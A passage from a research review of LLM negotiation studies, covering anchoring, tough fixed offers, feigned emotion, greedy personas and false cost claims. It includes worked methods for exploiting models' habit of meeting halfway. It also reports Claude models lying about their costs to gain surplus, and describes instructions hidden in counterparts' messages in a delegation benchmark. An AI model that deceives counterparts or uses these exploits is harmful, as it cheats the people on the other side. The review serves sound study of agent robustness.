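The paper's own example, in which Sonnet miscounted its own holdings, suggests error. A model that gets the number of items wrong will also get the value of the deal wrong, and can accept a terrible offer while trying to maximise its payoff. The other results fit this explanation. Reasoning roughly halved the mistake, as one would expect if the problem were arithmetic, and extra strategic guidance reduced blatant mistakes. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports similar problems in negotiations over consumer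 purchases, where some AI agents overspent or made unreasonable deals.

One miscount doesn't show how many of the bad deals had the same cause, though. Extra reasoning might also give a model time to notice that it doesn't have to agree. And the reasoning version still accepted a loss in a quarter of its turns, which is a lot for a model that can do far harder sums.

A simple experiment could show whether a model accepts a bad offer because of an arithmetic error or a disposition to agree. Before each decision, the model would write down the value of the offer and of its outside option. If it writes 52 for an offer worth 10, the cause is arithmetic. If it correctly writes 10 for the offer and 45 for the outside option but accepts anyway, the cause is a disposition to agree. A calculator would fix only the arithmetic errors.

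### Good against Sonnet, bad against the field

Tough was the best response to the Sonnet models. But in the wider field it had a regret of 49.5, presumably because better bargainers refused its offer and left it with only its outside option.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a tough bargainer earns 90 from a partner that yields and 30, its outside option, from everyone else, while an ordinary bargainer earns 55 from everyone. The tough bargainer comes out ahead only if more than about 42% of its partners yield, so it would do worse than the ordinary one in a population with few Sonnets.

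This protects the population better than it protects Sonnet's owner. A seller who meets buyers at random can't profit from stubbornness if most of them refuse, but one who can identify the buyer's model can be stubborn only with those that yield. A low average return to stubbornness doesn't discourage that. Regret against an equilibrium mix doesn't capture this danger because it assumes that a strategy has to treat every opponent alike.

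At the other end of the ranking, OpenAI's o3-mini gave away the most and still did best. It could do this because the players valued the items differently. If hats are worth 2 to me and 20 to you, I lose little by giving you the hats, and you become much more likely to let me keep something else. In a negotiation over price alone, every unit one side gives up goes straight to the other, so o3-mini's success doesn't show that giving more away would help there.

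Smithline and colleagues conclude that o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable models and best balanced welfare and fairness, while the tough strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 3.7 several times.

### The pull of the first offer

The Tough strategy combines an extreme opening offer with a refusal to change it. The opening offer alone may account for some of the strategy's effect. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) listed anchoring among the irrational behaviors of GPT-4 and other models of its time.

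Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied this in a more complicated negotiation. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B bargained over the price of a car and nine other terms, such as the vehicle type, the delivery date and the warranty. In each trial, the researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (everything it wanted). Among the deals that closed, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45.

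In 123 negotiations over sedans, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight that either side put on price had little relation to it. A seller who cares a lot about price should hold out for a high one and give ground on other terms, but this barely happened.

The researchers didn't assign the opening prices, so this is a correlation, and something else in the conversation could have influenced both the opening and final prices. Assigning openings at random would test whether they affect the final price. People also follow first offers, with a correlation of 0.62 in the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, but in people the effects shrink as the number of issues grows. The models' final prices tracked the opening closely even in a car deal with ten terms. The house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* had a similar pattern. People opened within \$500 of the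 midpoint of the possible range, where they also settled. Every model buyer opened at the seller's floor, and two of the four models usually closed there.

### Concessions without a price

Cosentino and colleagues also found that when buyer and seller wanted different options for terms such as the vehicle type or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. A seller who gave way on these terms should have been able to charge more, but the final price differed by less than \$1,000 on average from the price in deals where the buyer gave way.

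To follow this turn by turn, the researchers used each model's written reasoning to identify what it believed the other side wanted. They then calculated two quantities for each new offer:

$$c=\sum_f \max(0,\,d_f\,\Delta_f),\qquad g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the offer on a given term, and $d_f$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the direction the model thinks the other side prefers. The concession $c$ adds up all the moves towards the other side. The own gain $g$ averages the moves on the model's $K$ most important terms, counting a move in its favour as positive. The weight the model puts on term $k$ is $\theta_k$.

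Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the trade-in allowance, and cuts the price by a tenth of its range because the buyer wants a lower price. Its concession is 0.1 and its own gain is $-0.05$. If it also insists on reducing the trade-in allowance by three tenths of its range, its own gain becomes $+0.1$, and the seller has made a trade instead of giving something away. In the experiment, own gain on turns with a concession was typically near zero or negative.

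When the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score in closed deals rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's reasoning showed that it understood the list, but it used the list to decide what to give away.

The buyer's gain disappears if negotiations that end without a deal count as zero. The share of these impasses rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller had the list. With impasses counted, the seller's average fell from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stayed at about 0.56. But the impasse rates are noisy, because two runs of what looks like the same setup, with neither side informed, ended without a deal 13% and 5% of the time. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, another open model, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and left the impasse rate about the same, so impasses don't explain the buyer's gain there.

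The replication also produced a different result for buyers. Qwen's buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted, whereas DeepSeek's buyers accommodated. Sellers accommodated with both models.

The instructions explain some of this softness. The researchers told both sides that "making a deal is important" and that any deal better than walking away beat no deal. They told them to converge from the sixteenth turn, and to accept any offer above their walk-away point in the final round. That point was the worst contract within each side's range, so almost any offer qualified. Both sides had the same instructions, so the prompt doesn't explain why sellers gave up more than buyers. But under these instructions, an opponent like tough would only have to repeat its offer until the final round for either side to accept it.

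Requiring the models to plan each trade didn't help much. Before every offer, each side had to name something to give up and something to demand in return. Informed negotiators then failed to reach a deal 20% of the time instead of 13%, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient. In one example, the buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a \$7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller countered with accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance to \$5,000. Each proposal made sense on its own, but the exchange brought them no closer to a deal.

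### Beyond haggling

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports the same weaknesses in other games. It compares language models with calculated equilibria and with rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone. The models conceded too much, were vulnerable to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

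Departing from equilibrium isn't always a weakness, however. In a standard public goods game, the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, although they would all be better off if everyone contributed. A group of models that contribute therefore does better than a group of rational players. Testing a model against adversarial opponents is more informative than comparing it with equilibrium, because it measures what someone can take from the model.

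### Would newer models hold out?

Some evidence suggests that newer models would avoid Sonnet's mistake. Liang and Xu's flagship models never agreed to a loss against copies of themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model than Sonnet 3.7 from the same company, did well against Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterparts. *PieArena* (2026) reports that frontier agents negotiate about as well as MBA students. But none of these results comes from repeating the same miserly offer until the model accepts or walks away, and a good average can hide a weakness against one kind of opponent.

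*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that stronger agents switch from playing fairly to exploiting weaker ones at a point within the range of current frontier models. The difference in ability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games, dividing items and budgeting. A weaker model may therefore face opponents that work out for themselves when to hold firm.

Better arithmetic would stop a model from accepting less than its outside option, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving in to offers above it. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player that nobody suspects of obstinacy does badly. If the suspicion that B is obstinate falls from 1% to 0.1% in the earlier example, where both sides demand 70, B gives in at the start 98% of the time and A expects to get 69 of the 100. B gets the worse deal even though it reasons correctly, because A is almost certain that B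 is rational.

Language models are unusually exposed to counterparts who refuse to move, since anyone can buy access to the same model and test in private how it responds to a fixed demand. Owners usually keep their instructions to the model secret, which protects it. A counterpart who knows that the model is accommodating by default still can't be sure that this copy hasn't been told to refuse anything below half.

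## Do feigned desperation, insults and emotional pressure win a larger share?

Some bargainers plead poverty, weep, throw insults or warn that the offer expires tonight. Between people, these tactics can work because they make the listener feel pity, guilt or alarm. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoEmo* that they can also work on a language model, even if it feels nothing. The model learned to write from human text, where emotional cues go together with particular responses.

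In early 2024, researchers reported that begging won GPT-4 a larger share when it bargained with a copy of itself. Results for later models are more mixed. The side that uses emotional tactics often loses more from failed deals than it gains from better prices, and low offers and refusals to concede seem to affect the outcome more than the language that accompanies them.

### Begging and insulting GPT-4

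The early result comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, which introduced a testing platform called NegotiationArena. Two copies of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 played three games. In an ultimatum game with several rounds, the player who moved first held \$100, and the two had up to eight turns to agree on a split or get nothing. In a sale, the first player tried to sell an item that had cost 40 to a buyer who valued it at 60. In a trading game, each player started with 30 tokens of two kinds. All tokens were worth the same, so any gain for one player was a loss for the other.

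The opener always had ordinary instructions. The responder had either ordinary instructions or an added persona. The desperate persona had to fake desperation and "supplicate and beg", while the cunning persona had to be sly and to humiliate and insult its opponent. Each version of the responder played each game 80 times.

Feigned desperation raised the responder's payoff by up to about 20%. The most striking change in who came out ahead was in the ultimatum game. The responder almost never got more than \$50 with ordinary instructions, but the cunning responder got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that had a winner. In one of these games, it dismissed an offer of \$50 as barely an improvement, demanded at least \$70 and settled for \$65.

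Yet the cunning responder averaged about \$49, the same as a responder with ordinary instructions. The win rate leaves out ties, including games in which both players get nothing. If the cunning responder's deals averaged \$65, as in that example, an overall average of \$49 means that about a quarter of the games ended without a deal and the opener averaged about \$26 instead of roughly half. The insults would then have cost the opener about \$25 per game without raising the responder's average.

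These failures fit another of the paper's findings. In the classic ultimatum game, with one offer and one reply, GPT-4 accepted almost anything above zero and sometimes named the game in its reasoning. In a version with one more turn, it became less willing to accept as the offer shrank, even though accepting was still the profitable choice. So GPT-4 refused unfair offers when the game was less familiar, which would make an insulting opponent's high demands risky.

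The sale was a poor test of begging because a desperate buyer could gain very little more unless the seller sold at a loss. In the paper's main comparison, which used no personas, GPT-4 as a buyer already got 19 of the 20 units of surplus, paying 41 on average across four different sellers.

The personas also changed the players' goals, not just their tone. In the ultimatum game, the ordinary instructions told both players to negotiate a split. The desperate player's instructions added that it should beg "to get more dollars", and the cunning player's that it should get more than its opponent. An ordinary GPT-4 that was offered half called the offer very generous and accepted at once. A responder told to get more would probably have countered, even without begging. The researchers didn't test a polite responder with the same goal, so some of the gain they attribute to social behaviour may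 come from the goal. In a separate test, however, telling GPT-4 buyers to be "self-interested" didn't significantly improve their counteroffers, so a plain instruction might not have worked as well as the personas did.

### Meeting in the middle

GPT-4's way of making offers also made it easy to exploit. In 100 sales, the researchers varied the seller's cost from 20 to 40 and the buyer's valuation from 60 to 80. The seller's opening price and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher opening always went with a higher final price. Part of that correlation probably reflects costs, because a seller who paid 40 has a reason to open and close higher than one who paid 20. But the paper also found that GPT-4's next offer tended to lie midway between the two sides' last offers, which would by itself anchor the final price to the opening price.

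If both sides followed this rule exactly, each offer would be

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t+p_{t-1}}{2}.$$

The sum $p_t+\tfrac{1}{2}p_{t-1}$ then stays the same from turn to turn, so the offers converge on a price that depends only on the two opening offers:

$$p_{\text{final}}=\frac{p_1+2p_2}{3}.$$

If the seller opens at 60 and the buyer replies with 40, they end up at about 47. If the seller opens at 90 instead, they end up at about 57. The formula doesn't include costs or valuations. A player who knows that the other side follows the rule should therefore make an extreme opening offer.

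Refusing to move is even more profitable. If the buyer stays at 40 and a seller who started at 60 keeps meeting it halfway, the seller's next offers are 50, 45 and 42.5, so after three replies the seller has given up most of the surplus. A desperate buyer who keeps saying that 40 is all it has gets these concessions whether or not the story moves the seller. The "tough" strategy, which took so much from Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't use a story.

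GPT-4 sometimes compromised when it made no sense to. The researchers gave some buyers a valuation about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers bid above the asking price 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers, although they could have simply accepted the asking price or bid below it. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 believed it had to compromise to negotiate well, so a buyer with a very high valuation moved up towards its own limit.

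Confusion could also lead GPT-4 to concede. In one ultimatum game, it offered a fair split and its opponent, the weaker GPT-3.5, replied with a trade that the rules didn't allow. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of its money, even though GPT-3.5 hadn't pleaded or made threats. Some of what looks like susceptibility to emotion may be a more general tendency to concede when a conversation isn't going smoothly.

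Anchoring still seems to work on models newer than GPT-4, judging by the 2026 car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran. So a counterpart who opens with a low bid and a sad story may well get a good price from a newer model, but the bid could account for most of the effect.

### A buyer that learns which mood to show

Instead of relying on a fixed persona, which is a crude tool, a counterpart could try different moods on a particular model and keep whatever works. Long and colleagues automated this for buyers. They used 20 Craigslist listings, including electronics, furniture, cars and rentals, with prices from \$50 to \$5,000. GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, which made nine pairings.

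On every turn, a line in the buyer's instructions told it to feel one of seven ways: angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. A table of 49 probabilities determined which mood was likely to follow which. The researchers started with a population of 20 such policies, tried them out in negotiations and gave each a score:

$$R=\alpha\,\frac{b}{1+\log e}.$$

Here $b$ is the buyer's saving, the share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost that the buyer negotiated away, $e$ is the number of rounds, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Failed negotiations scored zero. With a saving of 40%, a deal in 12 rounds scores about a fifth less than a deal in six. Policies with better scores were more likely to pass on their sequences of moods, which the system recombined and randomly altered over five generations.

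In all nine pairings, the evolved buyers saved more than buyers with no assigned mood or a single fixed one. They also needed fewer rounds and closed nearly all their deals. In one set of runs, savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%. Five more generations brought no improvement. Even with savings of 41.7%, the seller kept more than half of the gap between its cost and its asking price.

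The results for fixed moods tell us more about whether begging still works. Buyers with a constant negative mood often did better than buyers with none, but the effect depended on the seller:

- GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust but held firm against sadness and fear.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro barely responded to any of them.

A tearful approach that worked on GPT-4 in 2023 therefore had little effect on a newer, smaller model from the same company. Negative moods also made negotiations more likely to break down, as the insults did in the ultimatum game.

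The success of the evolved policies is harder to interpret. Long and colleagues evolved each policy against a particular seller and then tested it on that same seller. This is a realistic threat, but it doesn't show that the policy would work on other sellers. They also didn't run the same search over neutral phrasings. A buyer that tries many ways of talking and keeps the best one might improve even if none of them expressed emotion.

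The instructions also helped the buyers. They told buyers to open at around half the asking price, and told both sides to consider accepting or meeting halfway once they were within \$10 of each other, which is a fifth of the price of a \$50 item.

Two of the published transcripts show how hard it is to separate the effect of feigned desperation from that of the opening bid. In both, the seller listed the same crystal chandelier at \$120. The first buyer opened at \$60 with a heavy sigh, said it would have to skip meals, and paid \$100. The second opened at \$104, said plainly that it was short of money, and paid \$108. The halfway rule predicts about \$80 for the first buyer and \$109 for the second, so the different openings are more than enough to explain the different prices. The first buyer also bargained badly. At one point it wrote the seller's reply itself, agreed to \$96 in that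 invented exchange, and then accepted \$100 from the actual seller.

The sellers weren't entirely neutral either. Long and colleagues state that they gave sellers no emotional instructions, but the published seller template has a line for an emotional state, and the sellers in several transcripts sigh and grieve over their goods.

### Moods on both sides

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, independently assigned buyers and sellers one of six moods each, giving 36 combinations. The agents negotiated over 350 consumer products, from groceries to real estate, with three repetitions of each case. The study used five models, all from 2025 or earlier: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model negotiated only with a copy of itself.

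Half of the negotiations had no acceptable outcome, because the buyer's budget was only 80% of what the product had cost the seller. In the other half, the buyer could spend 20% more than the retail price. Including the negotiations with no acceptable outcome halves the deal rates, so the comparisons between moods matter more than the rates themselves.

| Mood | Deals when the buyer has it | Buyer's discount on the retail price | Deals when the seller has it | Seller's markup on cost |
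|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 18.1% |

Fearful buyers got twice the discount of neutral ones but gained less on average, because fewer of their negotiations ended in a deal. If a product retails for 100 and the buyer can spend 120, a neutral buyer pays about 91 and gains about 29, while a fearful one pays about 83 and gains about 37. Multiplying these gains by the deal rates gives an average gain per negotiation of about 4.4 for the neutral buyer and 1.3 for the fearful one, compared with about 1.9 for a sad buyer and 8.7 for a happy one. These figures are rough, since they come from multiplying averages across products and models, but the gaps are large.

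Every model closed fewer deals as a sad buyer than as a neutral one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deal rate fell from 22.8% to 12.2%, though its discount rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's deal rate fell from 16.9% to 6.7%, and its discount did not improve.

Sad sellers got almost exactly the same markup as neutral sellers and closed slightly fewer deals. Angry sellers got a much higher markup, but they earned about a third less than neutral sellers when failed negotiations are counted as zero. Happy sellers earned slightly more than neutral sellers.

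Most of this comes from how a mood affects the agent that has it. Angry buyers rejected the seller's offer and walked away in 87% of negotiations. Their anger did put pressure on sellers, who cut prices faster per round for them than for any other buyers, but angry buyers left after about six turns and rarely benefited. The models stayed angry because their instructions told them to show the emotion throughout the conversation, whereas a human manipulator who feigns anger can stop once the price is right.

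The instructions also told each agent how to act on its mood, and some of the advice made sense only for sellers, such as telling fearful agents to "protect margins cautiously". Luca and colleagues therefore ran a version that named the mood without the advice, and the deal rates followed the same pattern. Two neutral agents should have had identical instructions in both versions, yet their deal rate was 16.4% in one and 18.7% in the other. Gaps of a couple of points therefore mean little, but the drop among angry buyers is far larger.

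These agents were told only to display a mood, whereas GPT-4's desperate persona was told to fake one to get more. That difference may explain why desperation helped in 2024 but sadness didn't help here. An agent that acts sad without a plan may negotiate like a discouraged person and give up. So the study is good evidence that adding an emotion to an agent's instructions is a poor way to improve its results, but weaker evidence that models resist deliberate begging.

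### The same offers in different words

In all of these experiments, the emotional agent could also make different offers, so the results don't show whether its words or its prices moved the other side. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, separated the two by scripting the counterpart's offers. In the benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a model negotiates a refund, bill, rent or sale on a person's behalf. The counterpart opens with a low offer (or a high one, if it is selling) and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a hidden limit each time the model refuses or makes a counteroffer. The limit shifts only when the model produces useful evidence, appeals to a supervisor or reveals something about its client's position.

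Each of the 252 situations comes in seven versions. In the cooperative version, the counterpart is friendly. In the urgency version, it makes the same offers on the same schedule but falsely claims that the current one is about to expire, although the offers keep improving. In the authority version, it makes the same offers but invents a law or company policy that caps them. Two other versions change the counterpart's economic behaviour. A lowballer opens with a worse offer and concedes slowly. A stonewaller claims that its offer is final. An institutional stonewaller also falsely denies that there is anyone to appeal to, while one that is a private person gives way after two firm refusals.

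The main measure, faithful success, is whether the model served its client properly. In one scenario, Ethan owes a hospital \$5,450. His agent may agree to pay up to \$2,650 without asking him, must ask about anything between \$2,650 and \$3,600, and may never agree to more than \$3,600. It also mustn't mention his inheritance. The agent succeeds if it reaches an agreement within these terms, or walks away when no such agreement is possible, without breaching his trust. It breaches his trust if it accepts a deal beyond his limit, agrees to something without the approval it needs, or reveals private facts, his weaknesses or his limit.

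Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across models, while a simple rule-based agent written with knowledge of the benchmark reached 92%. The table gives the change from the cooperative version of the same situation, in percentage points:

| Counterpart's tactic | Change in faithful success | Change in breaches |
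|---|---|---|
| False urgency | 0 | +1 |
| Invented authority | +1 | 0 |
| Lowball offers | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | −9 | +3 |

The small changes under urgency and authority could easily be chance. Lowballing and stonewalling both reduced success, but probably in different ways. Under lowballing, breaches rose by almost as much as success fell, which suggests that bad offers pushed models into breaking their clients' terms. Stonewalling brought a smaller rise in breaches, which could also be chance, so many of the extra failures were probably cases where the models should have reached an agreement and didn't. When an institution stonewalled, the models asked for a supervisor only 56% of the time, although asking always helped.

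The averages understate how much stonewalling lowers capable models' success rates. The weakest four models succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time overall, so no tactic could reduce their scores by much. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, succeeded in 82% of cooperative cases, 82% of urgent ones and 83% of those with an invented rule, but only 56% of those with a stonewaller. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B fell from 59% to 23% against stonewallers and barely changed under urgency.

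This is good evidence that false deadlines and invented rules don't make these models violate their instructions. But it doesn't show that these tactics cost the client nothing, because faithful success doesn't measure how good the deal is. A \$3,500 settlement that Ethan approves in the first round counts as much as a \$2,400 one. A model that hurried to accept because the offer seemed about to expire could lose its client a lot of money without any breach. Liu compares the tactics on success, breaches and disclosure of the client's limit, and none of these measures would capture that loss.

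Models told the counterpart their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In this benchmark, a counterpart who learns the limit offers exactly that and won't improve on it. When Liu inserted a single sentence into two models' messages that revealed the limit, the models lost about 30% of the best achievable gain in the cases where a comparison was possible. Liu acknowledges that real counterparts may be less ruthless. Urgency didn't make models reveal the limit more often, but direct attempts to extract private information raised breaches by about four points. Instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages did more damage on average than any of the bargaining tactics, though they are more an attack on the software than a way of bargaining.

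The counterparts in Liu's benchmark never begged or used insults, so it doesn't directly test the effect of pity or intimidation. It also left out the leading commercial models and ran the others with extended reasoning off or set low. That may have made them more vulnerable than they would be in use, which makes it more impressive that urgency and authority didn't sway them.

### Do these tactics still work?

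The most direct test on a recent commercial model points the other way. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against three kinds of difficult seller. One begged desperately for a higher price, one used threats and harsh language, and one praised its own position and refused nearly all offers. General-purpose models struggled to get any meaningful value from these sellers. Even OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with high reasoning effort, earned close to nothing, while a buyer the researchers had trained for the task kept a positive surplus.

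GPT-5.4 isn't generally that weak a bargainer, since it took more than half of the surplus against Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterparts. The comparison is loose because the products, rules and opponents all differed, but it suggests that the hostile sellers reduced GPT-5.4's share.

It is less clear whether the begging and insults caused the loss. The seller's instructions were to plead for a higher price, so it presumably held out for one too. An average gain near zero can come from paying the full limit, from failing to reach a deal, or from bad deals cancelling out good ones. If the unyielding seller did about as much damage as the begging one, pleading added little to the effect of refusing.

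In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), one model's private reasoning described the other side's emotional appeal as a negotiation tactic to ignore. But a model can recognise a tactic and still concede, much as Cosentino and colleagues' sellers understood the buyer's priorities and conceded anyway.

The 20% gain from feigned desperation looks specific to GPT-4 in 2023 and shouldn't serve as an estimate for current models. Later models differ in which emotions affect them, if any do, and the best controlled comparison of wording found almost no effect on whether models kept to their clients' terms. The GPT-4 experiments also uncovered a tendency to move towards whatever the other side last said, and this weakness has persisted more than the effect of desperation. It lets a begging buyer profit from making a low bid and refusing to raise it, a tactic that would also work without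 the begging.

Emotion could still have an additional effect, since none of these studies held the offers fixed and varied only the pleading. With small changes, Liu's scripted counterpart could test this by making identical offers in a neutral tone, in tears and with insults, while the experimenter recorded the client's surplus as well as the breaches. If a current model accepted worse terms from the tearful version, pity would be a real weakness. If it accepted the same terms from all three, its owner should focus on the offers rather than the tone.

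## What do greedy instructions and false claims gain?

The simplest way to make a model bargain harder is to instruct it to get as much as possible. Its owner can also leave it free to mislead the other side about its costs. If offers matter more than tone, greedy instructions should work better than tears or insults. With older models they often did, though sometimes many deals failed as a result. It is harder to show that false claims gain anything. In a 2026 experiment with recent models, the better-informed side regularly misled its counterpart and still got the smaller share.

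### One greedy party among six

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested greedy instructions on GPT-4 in a six-party negotiation. In one version, the company Eventix wants to build a sports zone on the Scottish coast. It has to reach terms with the ministry that would fund it, an environmental group, a trade union, the city's governor and the neighbouring cities. The parties negotiate over five issues, including the size of the grant and the protection of wildlife, with 720 possible deals.

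Each party has secret scores for the options, which total at most 100 for any deal, and a minimum total it should insist on. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry. Only about 55 of the 720 possible deals do. After 24 turns of discussion, Eventix proposes a final deal. If it fails, each party generally gets its minimum.

By default, the instructions told all six parties to look for a balanced deal. In other versions, they told one or two parties to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. A third kind of instruction made one party a saboteur, which tried to isolate one of the others and did best if the talks collapsed.

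| Who departs from compromise | Successful final deals | Deals that suit all six |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 33% |
| A greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% | 30% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| A greedy project company | 27% | 9% |
| A saboteur that picks its own target | 63% | – |
| A saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | – |

Each row covers about 20 games, so the drop from 81% to 57% could be chance, but the drop to 27% is too large for that. Since a failed negotiation leaves each party with its minimum, greed helps only if the extra points in successful deals make up for the failures. A party that succeeds 57% of the time instead of 81% has to gain about 42% more above its minimum in each deal to do as well on average. A greedy Eventix would have to gain three times as much per deal as it would at 81%.

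Compromising parties shifted towards the greedy one. In one game, they all settled on the deal that gave the greedy party its highest score. In another, Eventix accepted the strongest environmental protection, which was worth nothing to it, instead of the middle option, which was worth 7 points. Its final proposal scored 49, below its minimum of 55, but would have scored 56 with the middle option. The concession made the deal fail, so the greedy party lost too. Confusion contributed, because Eventix hoped for a ten-point bonus for unanimity and at one point gave its minimum as 49. In a similar game, it noticed that its draft scored only 44 and asked for a bigger grant and lower compensation payments, which brought its score to 55.

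The saboteurs faced more resistance. Their proposals stood out from what the majority wanted, and the other parties often stuck with the majority. A lone buyer or seller has no majority to compare a proposal with. Attacking a particular party worked better, especially when the saboteur wanted the same things as Eventix and the ministry. The target then got a lower average score.

### Personalities that gain more and close less

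Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave copies of GPT-4 Turbo a personality instead of a greedy goal. For each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), they created one character high in the trait and one low in it. The instructions described the disagreeable character as competitive, hardheaded and inclined to stretch the truth, and the agreeable one as yielding under conflict. Each character negotiated with every other character, and with a copy of itself, for a share of \$100. If a pair didn't agree within six rounds, both got nothing.

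When the disagreeable character reached a deal with the agreeable one, it took \$67 if it moved first and \$59 if it moved second. But it reached no deals with three of the ten characters, one of which was its own copy. Even if it had always taken \$63 from each of the other seven, it would have averaged about \$44, less than an equal split. Across all the games, the characters that reached deals most often earned the most. Low openness, like low agreeableness, led to larger shares but fewer deals.

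About 36% of these games ended without a deal. All the characters may have bargained unusually hard, because the rules included a sample turn in which a player demands \$75 and explains that it is lowballing its opponent.

The disagreeable character's advantage shrank when there was more to trade. In a second game, the players divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One player valued an apple at \$1, a banana at \$2 and a crepe at \$3, while the other valued them at \$3, \$2 and \$1. If they split each item evenly, each gets \$30. If each takes all of its favourite item and they share the bananas evenly, each gets \$40. The agreeable character was good at finding such swaps, so the two characters' results were much closer, and 89% of games ended in a deal.

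Toughness appeared more effective in the persona experiment in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* Six models from 2024 negotiated 1,737 sales of an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each player had one of six personas or, as a control, none. The table converts the average prices into shares of the 20-unit surplus.

| Persona | Share as seller | Share as buyer |
|---|---|---|
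| Competitive | 80% | 68% |
| Cunning | 75% | 65% |
| Selfish | 58% | 55% |
| Desperate | 38% | 66% |
| None | 38% | 45% |
| Cooperative | 19% | 38% |
| Altruistic | 18% | 38% |

Compared with no persona, competitive instructions gave a seller 42 more percentage points of the surplus and a buyer 23 more, while pleading helped only buyers. Failed deals can't have cancelled these gains, because only 4% of the competitive players' games were draws, a category that included both failed deals and sales at exactly 50.

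Individual sales were more lopsided than the overall averages show. Sales below 50 averaged 41.35 and sales above 50 averaged 59.53, so the side that did better usually took almost all of the gain from the sale. The second average is also close enough to the buyer's limit to suggest that some sales exceeded it.

Toughness prevented many deals in one experiment and few in the other, perhaps partly because the two experiments gave players different information. When two players divide \$100, both know that one player's demand for \$75 leaves \$25 for the other. When a seller asks 58 for an item, the buyer can't tell whether the seller is greedy or has a cost of 57. A high demand therefore provokes less resistance when costs are private, and a lie about the cost could in principle make the demand look reasonable.

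### What a false cost is worth

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give an example with two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The seller could sell elsewhere for \$1.29, so any higher price was a gain. It offered the item at \$1.95, a markup of 51%, and called this a fair price. This claim is less clearly false than an invented invoice, since \$1.95 would be halfway between the two sides' limits if the buyer's were \$2.61. But the buyer couldn't judge the claim because it didn't know about the \$1.29.

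Suppose the seller goes further and claims that \$1.95 is its cost. A buyer who believes this, and who wants to split the surplus equally, will propose the midpoint between \$1.95 and its own limit. In general, if the true cost is $c$, the claimed cost is $c'$ and the buyer's limit is $b$, the price and the seller's share are

$$p=\frac{b+c'}{2},\qquad \text{share}=\frac12+\frac{c'-c}{2(b-c)}.$$

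If the buyer's limit is \$2.61, the price rises to \$2.28 and the seller takes 75% of the surplus instead of half. Each dollar added to the claimed cost adds 50 cents to the price. An invented rival offer works the same way. But if the false cost exceeds the buyer's limit, an honest buyer will walk away from a deal that would have benefited both sides.

In a sale of a loaf of bread between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, the seller did almost as well. The seller's limit was \$1.32 and the buyer's was \$2.64. The seller claimed that \$1.50 barely covered its ingredients and time, and later that it couldn't go below \$2.30. They closed at \$2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. A buyer who believed the claim and split the difference would have paid \$2.47, but this buyer paid only the claimed minimum. The lie may not fully explain the price, since the buyer had already said it could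 buy bread elsewhere for just under \$2.65, which is almost exactly its limit.

### Knowing more and getting less

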